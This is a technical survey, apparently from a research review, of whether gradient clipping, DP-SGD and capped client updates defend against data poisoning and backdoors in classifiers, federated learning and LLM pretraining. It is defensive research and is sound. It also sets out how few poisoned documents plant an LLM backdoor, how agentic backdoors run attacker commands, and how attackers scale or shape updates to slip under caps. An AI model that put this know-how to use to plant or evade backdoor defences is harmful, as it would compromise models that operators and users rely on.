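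The share of poisoned examples at which protection fails varies between experiments. With about 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Razmi and colleagues used DP-SGD to keep a backdoor's success rate at or below 1%, but *Amulet*'s backdoor succeeded half the time at the same share. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, clipping removed a backdoor from a model trained on film reviews but not from one trained on short questions, although between 0.4% and 0.5% of the data was poisoned in both cases.

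### A filter that doesn't depend on the count

*Amulet* also tests ONION, a text filter that uses a language model to find and delete words that don't belong in a sentence. ONION cleaned both the training data and the test inputs. Attack success stayed between 6.8% and 8.3% at every dose from 6 to 3,367 poisoned sentences, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 2.6 points. ONION removed the trigger from every triggered input in every run, so the remaining successes, about 8%, are probably ordinary mistakes rather than backdoored predictions.

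The number of poisoned sentences makes no difference to ONION because it checks each sentence separately. It works only if the trigger looks out of place, as a meaningless two-letter string clearly does, so an attacker who used ordinary words might get past it. DP-SGD doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like, and at 67 poisoned sentences or fewer it gave a lower attack success rate than ONION. Because the two defences fail in different circumstances, an operator worried about both large attacks and inconspicuous triggers would have a reason to combine them, which Waheed and colleagues did not try.

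### Clipping alone against several poisons

Hong and colleagues had already seen protection weaken as the number of poisons grew, in a smaller experiment that tested clipping without noise. They repeated their clean-label attack on the linear model for Purchase-100, but let the attacker combine several poisons against each target. More than 94% of attacks then succeeded at every clipping threshold. Single poisons had succeeded against only 9.33% of targets at C = 0.1, so testing only single poisons would have greatly overstated the protection.

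Lowering the clipping threshold from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisons in a successful attack from 1.08 to 5.43, with a relative accuracy drop of just 0.011. Hong and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it does help against an attacker who can place only one or two records. But the training set had 10,000 records, so the attacker still needed to control only about 0.05% of it.

Thresholds below 0.1 didn't raise the number any further and began to reduce accuracy. This is probably because C is then smaller than the length of nearly every gradient, so lowering it again shrinks them all by the same factor, which slows training without changing the poison's share of each step. If so, clipping can cancel the advantage a poisoned example gets from a long gradient, but not the advantage a group of poisoned examples gets from having gradients that point the same way.

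Heavy noise stopped most of these attacks but made the models much less accurate. With C = 4 and a noise multiplier of σ = 0.4, the success rate against the linear model fell to 7.14%, and the number of poisoned examples needed rose to 27.5. The relative accuracy drop was 0.748, which would take a model from 80% accuracy to about 20%. With σ = 1, every attack on a small neural network failed, but the relative accuracy drop was 0.612.

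Using noise to defend against poisoning can greatly reduce accuracy, because DP-SGD adds noise to every weight. A linear model with 100 features and 100 classes has about 10,000 weights. At σ = 0.4, the noise in any single direction is typically 0.4C, which is less than one clipped poison can contribute, but its length over all the weights is about 0.4C × √10,000, or 40C. The attacker needs to push in only one direction, but the model doesn't work well unless most of its weights are roughly right. The attack may therefore have failed largely because the model was barely working.

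Hong and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss to DP-SGD adding the same amount of noise throughout training, even though gradients shrink as the model learns. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous pass through the data, but they don't test this, and it would give up the privacy guarantee.

### 250 documents in pretraining

Large language models learn from far more text than any of these classifiers do, and much of it comes from the public web. Earlier work on poisoning that text assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, and the number would grow with every larger model.

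In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more clean text but setting the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the generated text is, by more than 50.

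The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller sizes didn't change these results.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. When Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted a formula to these runs, with n examples in the dataset and β of them poisoned:

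attack success ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

According to this formula, if a dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to keep the same success rate. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoors, and fine-tuning a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model to answer in English almost removed the backdoor that made it switch languages.

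### Harder behaviours need more poison

In a follow-up by Anthropic and its research fellows, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) taught models a more dangerous behaviour, running an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They pretrained the models on 100 billion tokens that included the poison, then trained them on clean data to operate a computer's command line. At a poison rate of 0.1%, with an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The figure was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion.

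In the largest model, Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor triggered by a rare string worked far less often when they used far fewer poisoned documents. They did one training run for each amount. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 short documents, the attack worked on 20.0% of prompts. It worked on 0.8% with about 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500, and they attribute the higher rate at 2,500 to chance. The backdoor from 2,500 documents therefore survived the whole of training, but it rarely worked. A few hundred documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but nobody has shown that they are enough for this backdoor.

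The evidence on model size is also mixed. *Agentic Backdoors* reports stronger attacks in larger models. However, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which studied text that nudges a model to prefer one named entity over another, reports that larger models lost more of the effect in later training. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The effect can also grow slowly with the dose. In the smallest model before tuning, increasing the poison a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens, raised the shift in preference from 3.0 to 18.6 percentage points.

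### What a per-example cap would do to the count

None of these pretraining studies tested per-example clipping. Hu and colleagues used routine clipping of the whole batch's gradient, at a threshold of 1.0 in all four stages of training, and the backdoor still took hold. The defences Souly and colleagues discuss are data filtering, backdoor detection and further clean training.

One fine-tuning experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo may have come close to testing per-example clipping by accident. It used one example per batch, so any clipping would have acted on single examples. If OpenAI's fine-tuning service clips gradients, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to defeat a per-example cap. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of the service, so we can't tell whether it clips gradients.

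We can still estimate what a cap might do. In a single pass through the data with plain SGD, at learning rate η and batch size B, K poisoned examples that agree can move the parameters by up to

ηKC/B

The number of clean examples doesn't appear in this expression. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it should do little to weaken the backdoor, whereas correctly labelled images do counteract an attacker's flipped labels. This may be part of why the absolute number of poisoned examples matters more than the percentage, though Souly and colleagues didn't test that explanation. If it is right, a per-example cap would raise the number of documents an attacker needs, but it wouldn't make large datasets safe by diluting the poison.

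The longer poisoned gradients are relative to clean ones, the more clipping would raise the number of poisoned documents an attack needs. Only relative length matters, because language models usually train with optimisers such as Adam, which largely cancel any shrinkage that applies to all gradients equally. Hong and colleagues found that poisoned gradients were on average about 2.5 times as long as clean ones for random label flipping, and 7.5 times as long for one clean-label target. If the ratio in pretraining were in that range, a cap that made all gradients equally long would raise the number of documents needed from 250 to between roughly 600 and 1,900. For the largest model in the study, 1,900 documents would still be only about 0.001% of the training tokens. These figures are rough guesses, because nobody has published the ratio for poisoned pretraining documents.

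Evidence on learning rates suggests that the increase could be smaller still. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo to a sixteenth, the number of poisons needed for 80% success rose by a factor of 4.5, from 20 to 90. They also found that the same number of poisons works less well packed into a few batches than spread over many, and suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data for the attack to succeed. If the number of steps matters as much as their size, shortening each step is a weaker defence than the formula implies.

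Xu and colleagues found that the backdoor on DBPedia collapsed abruptly when they lowered the clipping threshold, which suggests that clipping can do far more than increase the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. However, their classifiers were small and they tried only one poison count per dataset, so we don't know whether ten times as many poisoned texts would have restored the backdoor.

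Deciding what counts as an example is also a practical problem. In pretraining, engineers pack documents into sequences of fixed length (4,096 tokens in the experiments of Hu and colleagues), and a cap would naturally apply to each sequence. Anthropic notes that an attacker who is sure of getting one web page into the training data could make the page longer. A long page fills several sequences, each of which can contribute a gradient of length up to C. Capping the combined influence of each website would stop an attacker from gaining influence this way, unless the attacker used several websites.

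### Varying the count and the threshold together

An experiment that could settle this would vary the number of poisoned examples and the clipping threshold at the same time, with no noise. Varying one at a time isn't enough, because the best threshold probably depends on the dose. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, analysed a model in which a cap C applies to each example's contribution and a share p of the data is poisoned. The error has two parts:

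error ≈ a · C^(−β) + b · p · C^γ

In theory, the error from training with clipping threshold C and an amount p of poison is aC^(−β) + bpC^γ, where a, b, β and γ are constants that depend on the data and the attack. The first term is the useful signal lost by clipping rare but informative clean examples, and the second is the influence of the poison. The total is smallest when C is proportional to p^(−1/(β+γ)). If β and γ are both 1, a hundredfold increase in poison makes the best threshold ten times lower, and the error at that threshold is still ten times larger. The theory covers accuracy on clean data, not backdoors, but it gives a reason to expect that a threshold chosen for one amount of poison will be wrong for another.

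The version that needs the least compute would repeat the *Amulet* experiment with the noise set to zero. Four poison counts, five thresholds and five repetitions make 100 fine-tuning runs. Pretraining experiments don't have to start from scratch either. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved checkpoint and planted the language-switching backdoor within a few hundred steps. Researchers could add per-example clipping to this method and record, for each threshold, how many poisoned examples it takes to reach 50% success.

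If the number of poisoned examples an attack needs increases severalfold as the clipping threshold falls and then levels off, as it did for Hong and colleagues, clipping only forces the attacker to use more of them. If the number rises sharply at some threshold while clean accuracy holds, the DBPedia result extends to large models and clipping is a serious defence. Repeating the sweep with ten times as much clean data would then show whether the number needed grows with the dataset, which it hardly does without clipping.

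## Whether limiting client updates stops backdoors in federated learning

In federated learning, an attacker who controls a client can write its update directly. If the server doesn't limit the update's length, that one client can overwrite the shared model in a single round. A cap on the length of each client's update prevents this, but researchers disagree about whether it stops attackers who keep their updates within the cap.

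### How one client can replace the shared model

Suppose n clients with equal amounts of data send updates Δ₁ to Δₙ in one round. The server adds their average to the shared model θ:

new θ = θ + (1/n) · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)

The attacker, client 1, trains a private model θ* that contains a backdoor but otherwise works normally. Sending θ* − θ would move the shared model only 1/n of the way towards θ*, so the attacker multiplies the update by n:

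Δ₁ = n · (θ* − θ), which gives new θ = θ* + (1/n) · (Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)

In model replacement, an attack Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced in 2018, the attacker scales up its update so that averaging moves the shared model to the attacker's chosen model, θ*. When the shared model has nearly finished learning, the honest updates are small and the result is almost exactly θ*. If clients hold different amounts of data, the attacker multiplies its update by the round's total number of examples, divided by the attacker's own number of examples and by the server's learning rate.

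Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured how much the attack depends on multiplying the attacker's update. One attacker took part in a single round of training on each of four image datasets. Without multiplication, the backdoor worked on between 0.07% and 2.69% of images containing the trigger, averaged over eight trigger patterns. When the attacker multiplied the update by 100, the backdoor worked on nearly all of them.

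If the server limits each client's update to a maximum length M and averages the updates from n clients, an attacker who controls one client can move the shared model by at most M/n per round. Moving it a distance D then takes at least nD/M rounds. With 30 clients per round, M = 3 and D = 2, the attacker needs at least 20 rounds, compared with one if updates are not limited. Whether the backdoor succeeds depends on how far the model has to move, how often the attacker takes part, and how strongly honest clients' updates counteract the attacker's.

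### A threshold of 3 on handwritten digits

Sun and colleagues tested a cap on client updates using EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 3,383 users with about 100 images each. In each round, 30 users each trained a small convolutional network for five passes through their own images. The attacker wanted the network to read certain users' 7s as 1s but still read everyone else's 7s correctly. Honest users held correctly labelled 7s from the targeted users, which made the attack harder.

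The attacker knew the clipping threshold and trained the backdoored model so that its update, multiplied by 30, would fall just under that threshold. With a threshold of 3, the backdoored model had to stay within a distance of 0.1 of the shared model. One attacker took part in every round, which corresponds to an attacker controlling 3.3% of users.

A threshold of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the cap rarely affected them. A threshold of 5 did not stop the attack. Adding a little Gaussian noise at that threshold then weakened the backdoor without much loss of accuracy. (The paper gives 0.025 as the variance of this noise in one place and as its standard deviation in another. The second reading makes the noise about six times smaller.)

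Even without a defence, the attack became less effective when attackers made up less than 1% of users. It was also harder to target the 7s of 50 users than those of 10, because the network had to misread more handwriting styles and honest users had more correct examples to counter the attack.

Sun and colleagues didn't claim that the cap would stop every attack. They noted that an attacker might directly design the most harmful update within the limit, instead of training a model and scaling up the difference, or might plan across several rounds. They also offered no method for choosing the threshold, and the margin is narrow, since the cap worked at 3 but failed at 5.

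### Inputs that honest clients don't have

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) built backdoors that target unusual but natural inputs, which are almost absent from honest clients' data. They trained an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and a sentiment classifier to label positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. These backdoors work without a trigger added to the input. Honest clients' updates don't correct the error on Southwest planes because those clients have no correctly labelled examples of them.

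One of their tests closely resembles the experiment by Sun and colleagues. It also used EMNIST, with 3,383 clients and 30 in each round, and aimed to make the model classify 7s as 1s. But the 7s came from Swedish church records of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, in handwriting that the other clients didn't have. The backdoor took hold even though the server capped updates at 2, stricter than the threshold that had worked for Sun and colleagues, and the attacker took part in only one round in ten. Backdoors also took hold under caps of 2 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on the tweets.

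The strongest versions of the attack keep the malicious model close to the shared one throughout local training, so the update is already within the clipping limit. A weaker version only changes the client's data and then trains normally. Clipping slowed this version, but the attacker could still plant the backdoor over many rounds.

Wang and colleagues then gave some of the unusual inputs, correctly labelled, to honest clients. In all five of their tasks, the attack weakened as honest clients held a larger share of these inputs, though it was still fairly strong when they held half. This partly reconciles the two studies. A cap keeps the attacker's updates small, and honest clients can cancel small updates if their data include similar inputs with the correct labels.

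They also offer a theoretical reason to expect a small push to be enough. Suppose that changing each of m inputs by at most ε would make a network misclassify them, as an adversarial example does. Then, under certain conditions, changing the weights W of one layer to W′ has the same effect on the unaltered inputs and leaves every other training example alone, with

‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε · √m / ρ

Here ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's inputs for all the examples. The easier a network is to fool, the smaller the weight change a backdoor needs, and a cap limits only the size of that change. A lower bound on the same change grows as the backdoored inputs get closer to ordinary ones, which gives an attacker a reason to choose unusual inputs. But the theorem requires the layer to have at least as many inputs as there are examples. EMNIST has 341,873 images, far more than the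 width of any layer in these networks, so the bound illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it for the models attacked in the paper.

The extra noise that helped Sun and colleagues could stop the Southwest backdoor, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images. As the noise increased, accuracy fell most on correctly labelled Southwest planes. A defence that suppresses rare patterns also suppresses what the model learns from honest clients with unusual data.

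### Triggers that need only a small change to the model

An attacker who can alter inputs at test time can also keep updates small by choosing a trigger that already tends to mislead the model. *FTA* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second neural network to add a different faint pattern to each image. The pattern makes the classifier represent the image much like a genuine member of the attacker's chosen class. Because the classifier can reuse the features it has already learned for that class, it needs only a small change in its parameters to give the wrong answer. The attacker retrains the second network as the shared model changes.

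In their tests, the attacker controlled one of the ten clients in each round of attack. Every round, the server discarded the longest and shortest updates and set the threshold to the average length of the rest. This cap weakened earlier attacks, including the rare-input backdoor of Wang and colleagues, on three of four image datasets. A cap close to the average length of an honest update therefore seems harder to get past than the fixed thresholds Wang and colleagues tested.

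FTA was the most successful attack on those three datasets. On the fourth, a set of handwritten characters called FEMNIST, the cap hardly hindered any of the attacks, and FTA eventually succeeded on more than 98% of images. Honest updates were longer there, at about 1.2 in the tenth round compared with 0.3 on FashionMNIST, so the cap, which was based on average length, was looser. When Qiao and colleagues made FTA's pattern fainter, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero on three of the four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST.

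*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker much less access to training. The attacker controlled one of 100 clients, and the server picked ten at random each round, so over the attack's 50 rounds it would pick the attacker five times on average. The attacker didn't know which defence the server used. To imitate the variety among real clients, the attacker trains several copies of the shared model with different learning rates and different parts of its own data, then searches for one trigger that fools every copy.

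The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 just after the attack ended. Neurotoxin, an older attack, places a backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change, and A3FL adapts its trigger to the shared model.

| Attack | Malicious clients out of 100 | No defence | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 10 | 63.50% | 3.35% | 0.53% |
| A3FL | 1 | 99.20% | 99.24% | 23.69% |
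| A3FL | 5 | 100% | 100% | 79.36% |
| DOPA | 1 | 100% | 100% | 90.64% |

When all clients have equal weight, a threshold of 0.1 lets one attacker move the shared model by at most 0.01 per round, or about 0.05 over five rounds. DOPA succeeded nine times out of ten within that limit. Ten Neurotoxin attackers could together move the model ten times as far, but they almost always failed. The difference in success must therefore come mostly from the trigger and the direction of the updates.

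A trigger optimised to fool copies of the shared model may also fool a model that the attacker never touched, as an adversarial example would. This could raise the measured success rate, and no cap on updates could prevent it. Testing the same trigger on a model trained without the attacker would show how large the effect is. In A3FL, tightening the cap to 0.1 cut a single attacker's success rate from 99% to 24%, so at least some optimised triggers do depend on the attacker's changes to the model.

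DOPA changed ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.03 percentage points under clipping, so an operator watching accuracy would have had no warning. Two other defences limited the attack more than clipping did. Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, held the attack's success rate to 42.75%. FLTrust, which compares updates with one the server computes from its own clean data, held it to 46.02%.

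### Two thresholds in a network without a server

A trusted update also helps in peer-to-peer federated learning, which has no central server. Each peer trains its own model and averages in updates from its neighbours. In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) simulated 60 peers learning to read handwritten digits. The attacker controlled the best-connected 10% of peers, poisoned half of their training data and multiplied their updates by ten.

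They first applied one threshold to every update, including the peer's own:

- At 0.05, the models failed to learn.
- At 0.25, attack success fell from 100% to 40%, but accuracy dropped a lot.
- At 0.5 and 1, accuracy suffered less, but attack success climbed back towards 100%.

A peer needs a high clipping limit for its own update in order to learn, and a low one for updates from neighbours, who may be malicious. Syros and colleagues therefore replaced the single threshold with two limits, 1 for the peer's own update and 0.1 for each neighbour's. After 200 rounds, attack success was zero and accuracy was 96%. Under these limits, a peer's own update can be ten times as large as any single neighbour's, so an attacker would need about ten malicious neighbours to match it.

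The defence also worked when peers held different mixes of digits, although training was slower. On CIFAR-10, however, the peers needed about 50 rounds before their models were similar enough for averaging to help, and strict clipping during that time could stop them from ever getting there. Syros and colleagues therefore applied the cap only after those rounds. It then contained an attack by one peer out of 30 that had poisoned 0.5% of its data, but lower thresholds reduced accuracy more.

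The paper leaves attackers who know about the two thresholds to future work. Each peer trusts its own update by default, so the method doesn't transfer directly to a central server, which has an update of its own only if it holds clean data, as in FLTrust.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

Defenders of simple caps on client updates reply that these experiments give attackers far too large a share of the training. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument in the most detail. Two of its four authors work at Google, and one of them, Peter Kairouz, also worked on the study by Sun and colleagues.

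Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that research on attacks often assumes that up to 25% of clients are malicious. For Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. To write updates directly, an attacker has to break into each device, avoid detection, and keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Buying phones would cost about $25 each. Someone who could do all this at that scale could make money more easily in other ways, such as stealing passwords or advertising fraud. The researchers put the realistic limit at about 0.01% of clients for attackers who write updates, and 0.1% for those who only tamper with the data on a device.

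If each client's update is capped at M, attackers' average push on the shared model per round is at most M times their share of all updates, however many clients take part. At M = 3, a 3.3% share allows a push of 0.1 per round and a 0.01% share allows 0.0003. The smaller group needs about 330 rounds to push the model as far as the larger group can in one.

The table converts the experiments to this measure. For Nguyen and colleagues, it uses a second test, in which one attacker sent unmultiplied updates in every round.

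| Experiment | How often the attacker took part | Average share of updates | Multiple of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 1 of 30 clients, every round | 3.3% | 330 |
| Wang and colleagues, digits | 1 of 30 clients, every tenth round | 0.33% | 33 |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 clients, every tenth round | 1% | 100 |
| Qiao and colleagues | 1 of 10 clients, each round of attack | up to 10% | up to 1,000 |
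| Qin and colleagues | 1 of 10 clients, about every tenth round | 1% | 100 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, repeated | 1 of 10 clients, every round | 10% | 1,000 |

In that second test, backdoor success after 200 rounds averaged between 86% and 99% across the four datasets. Attackers who participate repeatedly therefore don't need to multiply their updates, although the test measured persistence rather than the effect of a cap. Nguyen and colleagues also studied eight attackers who didn't coordinate, each with a different trigger and target class. They took turns replacing the shared model, ten rounds apart, and each replacement largely erased the previous backdoor. Thirty rounds after the last attack, average success was below 28% on every dataset. Clipping would stop attackers from overwriting one another as well as the honest clients, so the attackers might interfere with each other less.

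Shejwalkar and colleagues backed their argument with experiments on three datasets, using between 1,000 and 34,000 clients. Their strongest attacker knew the threshold and sent updates of exactly that length, in a direction chosen to increase the model's errors. With a cap in place, every attack they tried reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, even when 1% of clients were malicious. The computation needed for the cap grows no faster than for plain averaging, whereas for filters such as Multi-Krum it grows with the square of the number of clients in a round. Much of the protection comes from selecting clients at random, since so few are malicious that most rounds include none.

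These attacks were indiscriminate, however, and a backdoor could be easier to plant. Every honest client counteracts an attempt to lower overall accuracy, in every round. There may be no such resistance to an attacker who wants the model to misread one airline's planes, so small pushes can add up, as the preparatory steps do in accumulative poisoning. Even under indiscriminate attack, the capped model lost some accuracy, though less than five points, over 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious. Multi-Krum and another filter, trimmed mean, showed no loss.

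Wang and colleagues have the most relevant evidence on attackers who rarely take part. They reduced the attacker's participation to as little as one round in 100, or an average of 0.1% of client updates when ten clients take part in each round. The backdoor took longer to appear but still took hold with enough training. They describe no defence in that experiment, so we can't tell from it how much longer a cap on updates would have delayed the attack.

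The 0.01% limit also assumes a very large system. Among 1,000 clients, a single compromised phone is 0.1%, and in a network of 100 it is 1%, the share that Qin and colleagues gave their attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that networks this small usually consist of organisations such as banks and hospitals, which have contracts with each other and professionally maintained software. They doubt that an attacker could take over one of these and keep control throughout training. Syros and colleagues are more worried about hospitals, because a breach at one could spread a backdoor to all the others. They also note that an attacker can create extra identities in open peer-to-peer networks, a problem that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume the operator has solved.

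### A test both sides could accept

Researchers could settle much of this by agreeing on attacker shares before comparing defences. Shares of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% would be reasonable, because they cover both large phone networks and small consortia. Testing 0.01% doesn't require an enormous simulation, because Sun and colleagues found that an attacker who appears at fixed intervals does about as well as attackers whom the server selects at random, or slightly better. With 30 clients a round, researchers could simulate a share of 0.01% with one attacker every 333 rounds, and 0.1% with one every 33.

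The experiment would need adaptive attackers who plan across rounds and are free to choose rare inputs or optimised triggers. It should also vary how many honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs, since this seems to explain much of the difference between Sun and colleagues' results and those of Wang and colleagues. For optimised triggers, it should subtract the trigger's success rate on a model that the attacker had no part in training.

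The most useful result would be the number of rounds until a backdoor works half the time, reported with the clean accuracy for each threshold and attacker share. An operator could compare that number with the length of a real training run. If even the best attack with a 0.01% attacker share needs more rounds than a phone keyboard's training lasts, a cap is enough at that share, even if it fails at 1%. The test should also cover fine-tuning of large language models, because the experiments above used image classifiers and small recurrent text models, and a cap that works for those may be too loose or too strict for a much larger network.

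## Whether the clipping threshold can be fixed in advance

Sun and colleagues' cap on client updates stopped a backdoor at a threshold of 3 but not at 5, so the exact threshold matters. The right threshold can also change during training. In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) tracked the average length of honest updates on three datasets and found that it fell in later rounds, so a threshold that suits the early rounds is too loose for the later ones.

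A fixed threshold gives less protection as honest updates shrink during training. Suppose a server averages updates from 100 clients, two of them hostile, and clips each update to a length of at most 5. If the honest updates start at length 5 and all point the same way, they add up to 490, and the attackers can contribute at most 10. Once the honest updates have shrunk to 0.05, they add up to 4.9, but the attackers can still contribute 10. In *SparseFed*, Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) point out that a falling learning rate makes this worse, because honest clients multiply their gradients by the learning rate before clipping. Near the end of training, an attacker can send an update hundreds of times longer than everyone else's without being clipped.

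Panda and colleagues tested several clipping thresholds on CIFAR-10, with 1% of 10,000 devices trying to make the model mislabel chosen images. The attack succeeded on every image at a threshold of 10, on 13.6% at 5 and on 1.4% at 1, but the threshold of 1 also reduced ordinary accuracy to 69.1%. At a threshold of 5, which otherwise looks like a good compromise, the attack still succeeded on every targeted image in four datasets when the hostile devices made up 2% to 3% of the total and colluded by all sending the same update.

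Honest updates also differ between participants, partly because their data differ. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, tested fixed thresholds of 0.02, 0.2, 2 and 20 on MNIST digits spread over 15 machines, three of them hostile. When the honest machines' data differed a lot, a threshold of 2 worked best. When the data differed as much as possible, a threshold of 2 gave only 25% accuracy under the worst attack, and 20 did better. With four hostile machines, accuracy at a threshold of 2 fell below 50% even in the less extreme of these two cases.

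Allouah and colleagues suggest that attacks lengthen honest gradients when workers' data differ. Honest gradients therefore tend to shrink when training goes well and can grow when an attack is working, which is when a fixed threshold clips them the most. In Halder and colleagues' theory, the best threshold also depends on the amount of poison, which an operator doesn't know in advance.

### Why a fixed threshold breaks a robustness guarantee

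Servers that expect hostile workers often replace the plain average with a more robust rule, such as a median. Allouah and colleagues judge such a rule by comparing its error with the disagreement among honest workers. Suppose n workers each send a gradient and up to f of them are hostile. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for every group S of n − f workers,

‖output − average of S‖² ≤ κ · (average squared distance of the gradients in S from their own average)

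The condition covers every group of that size because the server has no way to identify the honest workers. A smaller κ is better, and no rule can achieve a κ below f/(n − 2f). If the honest workers all send the same gradient, the right-hand side is zero, so the rule must return that gradient, whatever the hostile workers send.

No fixed threshold C can meet this condition. Suppose every honest worker sends the same gradient x, with length 2C. The honest gradients have no spread, so the output has to be x. But clipping turns each of them into x/2, and a robust rule that receives n − f copies of x/2 has to return x/2. This output differs from x by C, but the permitted error is zero for every value of κ.

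The damage in this example is mild, since the output still points the right way and a higher learning rate would make up for the lost length. Clipping does more harm when honest gradients differ. If one worker sends (3, 0) and another sends (0, 1), their average is (1.5, 0.5). Clipping both at C = 1 gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which turns the step from 18° to 45°. A fixed threshold provably loses the general guarantee, but how much training suffers depends on the data.

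### Adaptive Robust Clipping

Allouah and colleagues propose a threshold that the server recalculates at every step from the gradients it has just received:

1. Sort the n gradients by length, longest first.
2. Calculate k = 2(f/n)(n − f), rounded down to a whole number.
3. Set C to the length of the gradient in position k + 1.
4. Clip every gradient at C, which shortens at most the first k, and pass the results to the robust rule.

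With 10 honest workers and 3 attackers, n is 13 and f is 3. The formula gives 2 × (3/13) × 10 ≈ 4.6, which rounds down to k = 4, so the server cuts the four longest gradients to the length of the fifth longest. At most three of the five longest come from attackers, so at least two are honest, and the attackers can't raise the threshold above the length of the second-longest honest gradient. If they send very short gradients instead, they can lower it only to the length of the fifth-longest honest one.

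This method preserves the robustness guarantee but increases κ by at most 2f/(n − 2f), which is 6/7 in this example. The proof shows that the increase is at most the ratio of shortened to unchanged gradients in a group. Here clipping shortens at most four gradients in any group of ten, so the increase is at most 4/6. The general formula gives a larger bound because it ignores the rounding of k. A fixed threshold can shorten all ten gradients, in which case the bound doesn't exist.

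κ is already at least 3/7, so adding 6/7 at most triples it, but the larger κ still weakens the worst-case guarantee. In return, the output is never longer than the longest honest gradient, which robust rules alone don't ensure. Suppose two honest workers send (0, 1) and (1, 0) and an attacker sends (1, 1). Taking the median of each entry gives (1, 1), which has length 1.41, although both honest gradients have length 1. Adaptive Robust Clipping first shortens the attacker's gradient to (0.71, 0.71), and the median then has length 1.

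Allouah and colleagues use this property to prove that their method can beat the usual limits on robust training if the honest workers' gradients are small at the start. However, the theorem's constants make it hard to apply. In one simple case (B = 1 in their notation, where B measures how disagreement among honest workers grows with their average gradient), the usual limit on the share of hostile workers is one third. Below that limit, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the share is less than one part in 2,560 below a third, which requires more than 2,560 workers. Above it, the theorem still bounds the error, but only loosely. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental, and all the experiments used fewer than 20 workers.

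### Results on digits and photographs

In the hardest MNIST setting, each of 10 honest workers held images of roughly one digit. With three hostile workers added, a fixed clipping threshold of 2 worked well when the attackers sent the honest workers' average with its sign reversed. It failed completely when they computed their gradients on flipped labels (0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on), a cruder attack that requires no knowledge of what the other workers send. Adaptive Robust Clipping withstood both attacks.

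Most of the study's results use a worst-case score. For each of five attacks, the researchers recorded the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training, then reported the lowest of the five. This slightly overstates how well every method would do in practice, because an operator may not know when to stop training.

In the hardest setting, with one hostile worker among 11, robust rules without clipping scored about 15%, and adaptive clipping raised this to more than 85%. With three hostile workers, one rule still scored close to 70%. When the honest workers had fairly similar data, adaptive clipping made little difference until there were many hostile workers. With 7 among 17, it raised the score from below 40% to above 80%.

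With 16 honest workers and one hostile one on CIFAR-10, k was 1, so the method shortened at most one gradient per step.

| Robust rule | Different data, no clipping | Different data, adaptive clipping | Very different data, no clipping | Very different data, adaptive clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 60.0% |
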